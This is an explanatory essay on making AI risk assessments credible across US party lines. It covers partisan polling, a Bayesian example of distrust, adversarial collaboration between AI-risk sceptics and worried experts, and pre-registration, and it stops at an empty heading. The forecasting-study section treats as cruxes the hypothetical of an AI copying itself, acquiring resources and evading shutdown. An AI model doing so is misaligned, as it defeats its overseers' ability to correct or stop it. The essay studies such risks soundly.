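# Making technical AI risk assessments credible across political divides

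## Why a correct risk finding can fail to persuade the other party

An AI risk assessment is a technical judgement of how likely an AI system is to cause a particular harm and how severe that harm would be. The harm might be a novice building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or a model escaping its operators' control. A full assessment describes the harm, how it could happen and the safeguards against it, reports tests of what the system can do, and ends with a judgement of the remaining risk. The companies that build the models publish many of these assessments of their own systems, often when they release a new one. Government bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute also test models, as do private evaluators and university researchers.

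Very few readers can check a risk finding themselves. The tests require engineers, computing power and access to the model, sometimes before its public release. Researchers have to attack a safeguard to learn whether it holds, but many companies' terms of service forbid this, so outsiders who try risk a ban or legal action. Some of the evidence is also too dangerous to publish, since a full demonstration that a model can help build a weapon would show readers how to build one. AI has only the beginnings of a system for grading the strength of evidence, like those established in medicine. Members of Congress and voters therefore turn to easier questions about who wrote the assessment and what they stood to gain.

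A finding can be correct but have little credibility, which is the degree to which people who did not produce it, including opponents, accept it. One obstacle is partisan distrust, which means discounting a finding because its source is associated with the other political party or its allies.

### American opinion by party

Worry about AI has not been especially partisan in the United States. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use. Democratic concern had risen from 31% in 2021, while Republican concern had fallen nine points since 2023. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) at the University of Wisconsin surveyed 2,519 adults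 in October 2025 and found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society.

Polls from autumn 2026 show wider gaps between the parties. In a September AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (summarised in Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In an October University of Southern California poll of 2,980 people, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, 2026). The questions were worded too differently to give a clean trend, but the direction fits the one Pew recorded up to 2025. Majorities of both parties still expressed concern in both autumn polls.

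A campaign group's poll suggests more agreement between the parties. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels in June 2026. Respondents had to choose between those two options, and few people in either party like having no regulation. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight ways the poll asked about it. The age results are another reason for caution because they conflict with other findings. The institute found the least concern among young people, whereas Eom and colleagues found that 18- to 25-year-olds were the most likely to call AI very risky, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported more concern among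 people under 30 than among those over 60.

The parties differ more over whom to trust than over AI itself. Anderson and Bishop report that in a March 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to do so. Trusting a government to regulate AI is different from believing its test results, but the parties would probably still react differently to the same finding depending on whether it came from Washington or Brussels. Eom and colleagues describe AI as largely nonpartisan, but report that the parties differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

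Opinions of some technology companies now also differ by party. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI's 2024 score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By the 2026 poll, which Axios reported in May, the gap was 12 points. It had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Trump administration over safeguards against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, had a gap of 1 point and ranked much higher overall than OpenAI. Over the previous year, 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI, compared with 35% of Democrats.

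Neither party is widely trusted on AI. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll the same month. Ortutay and Sanders report that only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped on AI. An endorsement from a party's leaders might therefore add less credibility to an AI finding than to a finding on an issue where voters already defer to them.

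### Two suspicions

One suspicion is that industry shapes the findings. It is stronger among Democrats, but Republicans share it. In Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's survey, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. The suspicion has good precedent. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to play up doubt about the harm from smoking, and fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change while their internal reports anticipated severe damage. In AI, the company that builds a model usually runs the first tests on it and earns money when it passes. In late September 2026, President Trump and company leaders signed an accord providing for internal and external reviews, an arrangement Trump called self-policing (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed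 accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). People who fear industry influence will not be much reassured when such reviews find a model safe.

The opposite suspicion is that the people who warn of danger have an ideology to advance or a market to protect. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes veterans of the Biden administration. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated operation, tied to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. The commercial suspicion is worth considering, because open models compete with those that the leading companies sell, and a company can gain from strict rules if its rivals cannot afford to meet them. As for the political suspicion, some of the people who warn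 of danger did work in the Biden administration, but former officials can still be right about a risk.

Trump's own version was harsher. In posts on September 14, 2026, which ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) describes, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, grouped it with climate change, and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. The question is fair, but it fits poorly with the theory that the companies' warnings are self-serving. Those warnings would normally deserve more weight if the rules would ruin the companies themselves, and less if the rules would mainly ruin smaller competitors. The crux of the dispute is therefore who would bear the cost of the particular rules a company asks for.

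The president's position has also shifted. The day before the hoax posts, *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (Duster, 2026) reported that Trump was not against some guardrails. In early October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, and said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). In November he said "I don't mind guardrails" and signalled that he was open to working with Democrats on them (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

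Transcripts of that speech differ on what Trump opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", which would still allow strict American rules. Anyone planning a risk assessment for Republican readers should probably not assume that the party has a settled position for or against regulation.

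### A worked example

This kind of distrust need not involve stupidity or bad faith, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an honest assessor reports danger 90% of the time when danger exists and 10% of the time when it does not. The likelihood ratio of a danger report is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a reader updates by multiplying their prior odds by this ratio. A reader who starts out thinking danger is 10% likely has odds of 1 to 9, so the report brings them to even odds, or a belief of 50%.

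A second reader starts from the same 10% but thinks there is a 50% chance that the assessor would report danger whatever the tests showed. For this reader:

- If danger exists, the chance of a danger report is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.
- If it does not, the chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.55, or about 1.7, and belief rises only to 16%.

The two readers agreed on the probability of danger before the report and are 34 percentage points apart after it, though both followed the rules of probability. The second reader also trusts the assessor less than before. When danger is rare, a biased assessor is much more likely to report it than an honest one, so the probability this reader assigns to bias rises from 50% to about 85%.

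More accurate tests would barely help persuade the second reader. Even if the assessor's honest work never erred, this reader's ratio would reach only 2 and their belief only 18%. Reducing their suspicion of bias from 50% to 10%, without improving the tests, would raise their belief to about 35%. For this reader, spending money on the assessor's reputation for honesty is more persuasive than spending it on better instruments.

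A reader might instead suspect an assessor of the opposite bias, with a 50% chance that it would report safety whatever it found. Such an assessor would report danger 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of the time when the danger is real and 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is still 9. Because this bias can only suppress reports of danger, the reader can give such a report full weight, and belief in the danger rises to 50%.

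If both assessors examine the system and their errors are independent, the reader can multiply the ratios. The possible outcomes, as this reader sees them, are:

| Who reports danger | Chance if danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 43% | 3% | 63% |
| Only the one suspected of alarmism | 52% | 52% | 10% |
| Only the one suspected of complacency | 2% | 2% | 10% |
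| Neither | 3% | 43% | 1% |

Agreement between opponents is powerful evidence in either direction, but this reader would expect the pair to split more often than not, and a split leaves the reader exactly at the starting 10%. The reader would expect the pair to jointly report a real danger only about 43% of the time, whereas a single honest assessor would report it 90% of the time. The 43% assumes the suspicions are right; if both assessors were in fact honest, both would report a real danger 81% of the time.

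The assessors' independence also matters. If both relied on the same flawed test results, their agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of about 15.5. Belief would rise only to 50%, as it could have with the second assessor alone.

### Motivated reasoning

The readers in this example want only to get the answer right. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a person weighs evidence so as to reach a conclusion they already favour. Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 review that people who do this still look for reasons that would seem acceptable to a neutral observer. A reader who dislikes a finding may choose an estimate, such as a 50% chance of bias, because it lets them dismiss the finding. If the assessor answers that objection, the reader may look for another. No method of assessment is guaranteed to satisfy someone who reasons this way.

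Researchers dispute how often people do so. Dan Kahan and colleagues asked people to interpret a table of results, which they presented to some as a trial of a skin cream and to others as a study of a gun ban. People who were good with numbers did well on the skin cream version, but on the gun ban version they did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, which looks like the effect of political motive. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have objected that such experiments often cannot separate political motive from prior belief, because members of different parties start with different beliefs, and a fair-minded person should scrutinise a surprising result harder. The arithmetic above partly supports their objection, since even a reader with no motive can come to think worse of an assessor after an unexpected warning. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked across dozens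 of political issues for a "backfire effect", in which a factual correction strengthens the false belief, and hardly ever found it. Better evidence of honesty will probably sway many distrustful readers somewhat, and some not at all.

### Five candidate methods

Researchers and governments have several ways of making a finding harder to dismiss. One is adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views on a question design and carry out a study of it together. Because both sides take part, each has less reason to suspect the other of rigging the result, much as in the example of the two assessors. But the collaborators usually rely on the same test, so a flaw in it can mislead both sides.

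A bipartisan review panel has a balance of members or overseers from both main parties. Congress once ran an Office of Technology Assessment under such a board, and some proposals for an AI commission would revive the idea. If the panel can report only what both sides accept, it will often be unable to report a danger that is real but contested.

In a red team/blue team exercise, one group attacks a finding or a system and another defends it. This can improve accuracy, because a good attack can expose an error that the original authors would never have caught. The case that it improves credibility is weaker, because observers may believe whichever team they already supported, particularly if nobody is assigned to judge the result.

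Pre-registration means publishing a test's hypotheses, methods and decision rules before its results are known. It responds to the second reader's complaint that the assessor would report danger whatever the results. If the assessor has announced in advance which scores will count as dangerous and which as safe, readers can see if the assessor breaks that rule to report danger. A reader may still object that the assessor chose a threshold any modern system would cross, but that should be debated before the test is run.

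Shared test artifacts are the data, test items, logs, scoring code and samples that let each side rerun a test for itself. In principle, they make the assessor's motives irrelevant. But an AI tester can't share everything, because some items would help someone build a weapon, and later models may train on test questions once they are public. Most people will never rerun a test themselves. They will rely on someone from their own side who has, so the artifacts have to reach at least one competent person whom the doubters already trust.

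## An adversarial collaboration between AI risk sceptics and worried experts

Adversarial collaboration began as a way to settle academic disputes. Scientists who disagree normally run separate experiments and criticise one another in print, sometimes for decades. In 1988 the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, whose studies of goal-setting had produced conflicting results, published experiments they had designed together to find out why. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, popularised the approach under its present name. In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig, who disagreed about errors in probability judgement, published a joint test of the question with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

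The opponents first agree on the question, and often discover that they have been using the same word for different things. They then agree on a test, and each side writes down the result it expects. A neutral arbiter whom both sides trust settles disputes over the design and sometimes runs the analysis. Finally, the opponents publish the result together, whatever it is, and record any remaining disagreement about what it means.

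People who have tried adversarial collaboration tend to like it, but it rarely converts them to the other side. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 participants from 13 projects. Most thought the work was better than their other publications, and 27 would do it again. About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. These answers probably make the method look better than it is, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration.

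### The forecasting study

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among superforecasters, who are generalists with exceptional records in forecasting contests, was 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other. Critics suggested that the participants had not engaged enough with each other's arguments or that the tournament had the wrong experts.

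*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller, more intensive study that the institute ran next. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to give forecasts above 10%.

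Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which the pair had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned outside experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

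The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of the concerned group's drop. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them gave the policy response to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention to AI.

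A version of the research appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its abstract, on the Wharton School's page *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, states more bluntly that neither group changed its long-term risk estimates.

### How to score a crux

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Forecasters spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes from this list and about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was.

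One score, the value of information, measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer to a question. In an example from the study, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If an AI does this, her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28%. Otherwise it must fall to 15.7%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average to her present 20% (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20).

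The score is the expected fall in Alice's uncertainty, which the researchers measured on a logarithmic scale. For a probability *p*, uncertainty is H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). With logarithms to base 10, Alice starts at H(20%) = 0.2173 and can expect to end at 0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%) = 0.2128. This crux therefore scores 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce her uncertainty by 0.2173, so the crux achieves about 2% of the maximum. The concerned group's better cruxes achieved roughly the same percentage.

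A question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer to agreement, so the researchers also calculated the value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should narrow the disagreement between a particular sceptic and a particular concerned participant. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could do three things: work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The longer or shorter version of this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

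For the pair with the median score, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the forecasts were:

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Now | If testers find the abilities | If they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | 22.7 points | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

A finding of danger would push Yael and Blake further apart, to a gap of 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer, to a gap of 19.2 points, only if testers found no danger. Blake thought a finding of danger 15% likely and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, about one point smaller than before. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%.

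Some of this was unavoidable, because a person who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect a better than 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. That alone would bring the average of their possible later forecasts above 0.1%. The median sceptic would have raised their forecast tenfold, to 1%, if testers found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance that they would. Among the concerned participants, some thought such a finding would show that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, while others were reassured that testers would have caught it in time.

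Each camp's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not have changed their own estimate at all in response, and this question was also the most likely to widen the gap between the camps.

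This matters for making risk assessments credible, because an expert's change of mind may persuade only the people who already trusted that expert. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants probably expected peers whose reasoning they trusted to change their minds only in response to good evidence, and didn't mean that they would simply copy them.

Some popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median member of either group would not have changed their forecast if US economic growth averaged 4% a year, if the government required testing before release, or if AI became a partisan issue. The researchers counted AI as partisan if one party's supporters were at least twice as likely as the other's to call it a top priority, and both groups gave this a 20% chance by 2030.

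### Why the groups disagreed

The researchers considered four explanations for the gap between the groups. One was that the groups had not understood each other, but the study provides moderate evidence against this. In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. A few participants still complained of misunderstandings, and deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks, but ignorance of the arguments no longer convincingly explains most of the gap.

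The sceptics and the worried experts did expect different things to happen by 2030, which was another possible explanation for their disagreement, but the scores suggest that no single near-term event would resolve much of it. The study did not ask about combinations of events, so it could not show what effect several surprises together would have.

Different expectations about the more distant future explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in adoption. They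 also doubted that an AI would have any reason to kill everyone, or could do so easily.

The groups came much closer when the researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over 1,000 years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average self-reported wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The medians, which do not add up to exactly 100%, were:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
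|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

The sceptics put the risk by 3023 at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of this agreement comes from asking about a wider set of outcomes than existential catastrophe. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of outcomes by the same date it was less than five times as high. The rest of the agreement comes from extending the forecast by another 900 years. It is hard to know how seriously to take a forecast for 3023, and the sceptics' 30% may partly reflect reluctance to be confident about anything so distant. Still, it would be wrong to say the sceptics thought AI was safe.

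The last explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

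Part of the gap may come from using one number to express two kinds of uncertainty. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die on which one side certainly has a star and three more might have one. A person could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, but might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. A sceptic who counts only demonstrated dangers and a worried expert who counts every danger nobody has ruled out could differ in the same way, even with identical evidence.

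### How far to trust the study

The institute picked people from opposite ends of the debate, so the gap between them doesn't measure how far experts in general disagree. It also picked people who seemed collaborative, which should have made agreement easier. With only 22 participants, the study could not reliably rank many of the cruxes against each other.

The forecasts were also unstable, and people may not be good at predicting what will change their minds. Given about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two escalating disasters in which AI killed large numbers of people would raise their estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When the researchers asked for an hour's thought on the same question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting forecast. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their views, yet several lowered their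 forecasts during the study because governments were paying attention.

The wording of the METR question could also cause disputes. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely have all three abilities. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that one of the detailed criteria was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers to meet. If testers report a borderline result in 2030, the two camps could easily interpret it differently.

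The funding is a more obvious target for critics. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on AI risk, paid for the study, and its staff recommended concerned participants and some of the sceptics' reading. A critic like David Sacks, who blames alarm about AI on a well-funded campaign, could object that the funder helped choose the participants. But after 80 hours of work the median sceptic's estimate was 0.12%, which is probably not the result a foundation worried about AI hoped for. The funder's influence therefore gives more reason to doubt the choice of people and questions than the main result.

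The study also departed from Kahneman's procedure in ways that matter for credibility. The institute's staff moderated the discussions and wrote the report themselves rather than leaving it to the opponents, although participants suggested revisions. The report gives participants aliases, which probably helped them speak freely, but a sceptic known only as Blake cannot vouch for the findings to other sceptics.

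The institute sorted people into camps by their forecasts rather than their politics, so a Republican and a Democrat could have been on the same side. Bowes and colleagues (2025) used the same method on a partisan subject, bringing together psychologists to test competing claims about whether conservatives, or people at both political extremes, are more resistant to evidence. Across two pre-registered studies of 6,181 people, conservatives were more resistant than liberals by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. This is slightly encouraging for anyone hoping to reach both parties with evidence, but it doesn't show that either party would accept a finding about AI.

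### What has happened to the forecasts

Most of the 2023 cruxes will not resolve until 2030, so nobody can yet say which camp forecast them better. The 2022 tournament offers some early evidence. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that later occurred, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

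Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. That should reduce confidence in the sceptics' timelines, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters from that tournament. It is much weaker evidence against their low extinction forecasts, which also rested on doubts about what goals an advanced AI would have and how easily it could kill everyone.

One of the 2023 questions shows that a surprise about AI capabilities might do little to change views on catastrophic risk. It asked whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic put the probability at 20%, compared with 10% for the median concerned participant. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).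 Whether or not that meets the question's exact criteria, the answer had no value to the median sceptic as information about catastrophe.

### A joint essay by two rival camps

A less formal collaboration in 2025 looked for agreement between two camps that had each published a widely read account of AI's future that April. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a two-day workshop in July, members of both camps tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and failed. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then drafted a statement that the others revised until they could all sign it.

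The result, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), contains 11 points of agreement. Several depend on the idea of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The forecasts were:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, working mostly as a tool and unable to operate alone for long periods.
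- If strong AGI arrived within a decade, its effects would not be normal.
- Most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, will soon be saturated, possibly by 2027 or 2028.
- AI may still fail at mundane tasks such as booking a flight at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived by the start of that year.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.

The two camps also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, that developers should face transparency rules and independent audits, and that governments should build their own expertise. They thought that the spread of AI through the economy was generally good, but that a secret burst of rapid improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

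As of December 2026, the forecast about benchmarks looks accurate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The claim about autonomy looks doubtful, because the same report found that public models could complete half of some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The judgement that alignment is unsolved still stands, and METR's later review of Anthropic's risk report supports it. The predictions about mundane errors and strong AGI run for another two or three years.

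Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but that prediction has already failed, at least in mathematics. Besides the Erdős result, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important complexity result of the year so far. AI does worse where nobody can easily check the answer. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) found that two models given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments failed to match a training method that humans had recently invented.

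Both camps were looking at the same AI systems in 2025, so they could make the same mistake, and their agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Faster progress has not ended their dispute either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani, accepted that capabilities would keep improving quickly but still expected people and organisations to set the pace of change.

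### When nobody changes their mind

An adversarial collaboration can show which evidence is worth collecting, even if it persuades no one. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and would have ignored a change of heart among alignment researchers. An assessor who wants to reach similar sceptics should therefore fund tests before paying for endorsements. The forecasts are also on record, so in 2030 both camps will find it harder to claim falsely that they expected what happened.

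The method can also separate a dispute about probabilities from a dispute about what to do. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". The joint essay went further, with named opponents endorsing independent audits and stronger whistleblower protection. A legislator could cite it without deciding who was right about superintelligence. Neither project tested whether Republican or Democratic readers believed its conclusions, and neither chose its participants for their standing with either party.

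## Predictions registered in advance: the Cogitate test of two theories of consciousness

The forecasters in the 2023 study recorded their expectations, but both camps could still claim to have been right if a test result in 2030 is borderline. Pre-registration is meant to settle more of that argument beforehand by having researchers deposit a dated plan in a registry. A full plan states their hypotheses, what they will measure, how much data they will collect, what they will exclude and their decision rules.

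These details matter because a researcher who hasn't fixed them in advance can usually find something to report. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false success. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the plan names a single main outcome, the chance is 5%. Fixed exclusion rules stop a researcher from dropping participants whose data weaken the result, and a fixed sample size stops them from ending the study early because the results look good. However, pre-registration does not address the concerns of someone who suspects fraud.

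### Fewer successes in registered heart trials

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all 25 later trials in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and none of the earlier ones.

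Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have looked successful, depending on whether the two real successes were among the 12. That is close to the rate before 2000, so selective reporting could account for nearly all of the difference, though nobody knows how many researchers would have made the switch.

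Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their comparison doesn't prove registration caused the fall. Every early trial was unregistered and every late trial was registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. They cast doubt on some alternatives. The later trials were no less likely to compare a drug with a placebo, and industry had contributed money or medicines to 23 of them, which should have made positive results more common. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin studied what the trials reported, not whether doctors or patients trusted them, so their evidence concerns accuracy more than credibility.

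### The Cogitate experiment

Consciousness research also has a credibility problem, because supporters of each theory have mostly run their own experiments and found evidence for that theory. In 2018 a group of scientists began planning an adversarial collaboration, later named Cogitate, to test pre-registered predictions from two rival theories.

According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it across a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead. The information enters this network in a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

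Integrated information theory starts from the properties of experience and holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself as a unified whole. A quantity called phi measures this capacity. The theory's supporters expect the part of the brain with the most phi to be mainly at the back.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reported the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for particular targets. Researchers scanned 120 of them with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

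The theories' leading supporters approved the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing, but teams committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. These teams used about a third of the MRI and MEG data to refine their methods, registered the refined methods, and applied them to the rest. The final tests therefore relied on 73 MRI participants and 65 MEG participants, considerably fewer than the study's total number of participants.

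| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read what a person sees from brain activity? | In the prefrontal cortex, among other areas | Best at the back; adding prefrontal data will not help | Both areas revealed the type of picture, but only the back clearly revealed which way a face was turned. Adding prefrontal data did not help. |
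| When is the activity present? | In prefrontal bursts when a picture appears and when it disappears | At the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex responded when pictures appeared but not when they disappeared. Some activity at the back lasted, though not the information about which way a face was turned. |
| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Areas within the back of the brain, throughout | The registered measure supported neither prediction. |

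Workspace theory failed most clearly on its prediction of a burst of activity when pictures disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, but the same analysis detected it at ten electrodes in visual areas, so insensitive equipment is an unlikely explanation. Integrated information theory failed most directly on its prediction of sustained synchrony, which did not appear. Its supporters also correctly predicted that the back of the brain would reveal the most about what people saw, but this prediction was less central to their theory under the registered plan.

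Workspace theory did better on a different measure of connections between brain areas, which showed the predicted link with the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues labelled that analysis exploratory. Without a registered plan, readers could not have distinguished it from the main test, and workspace supporters could have presented it as a success.

### How each side read the results

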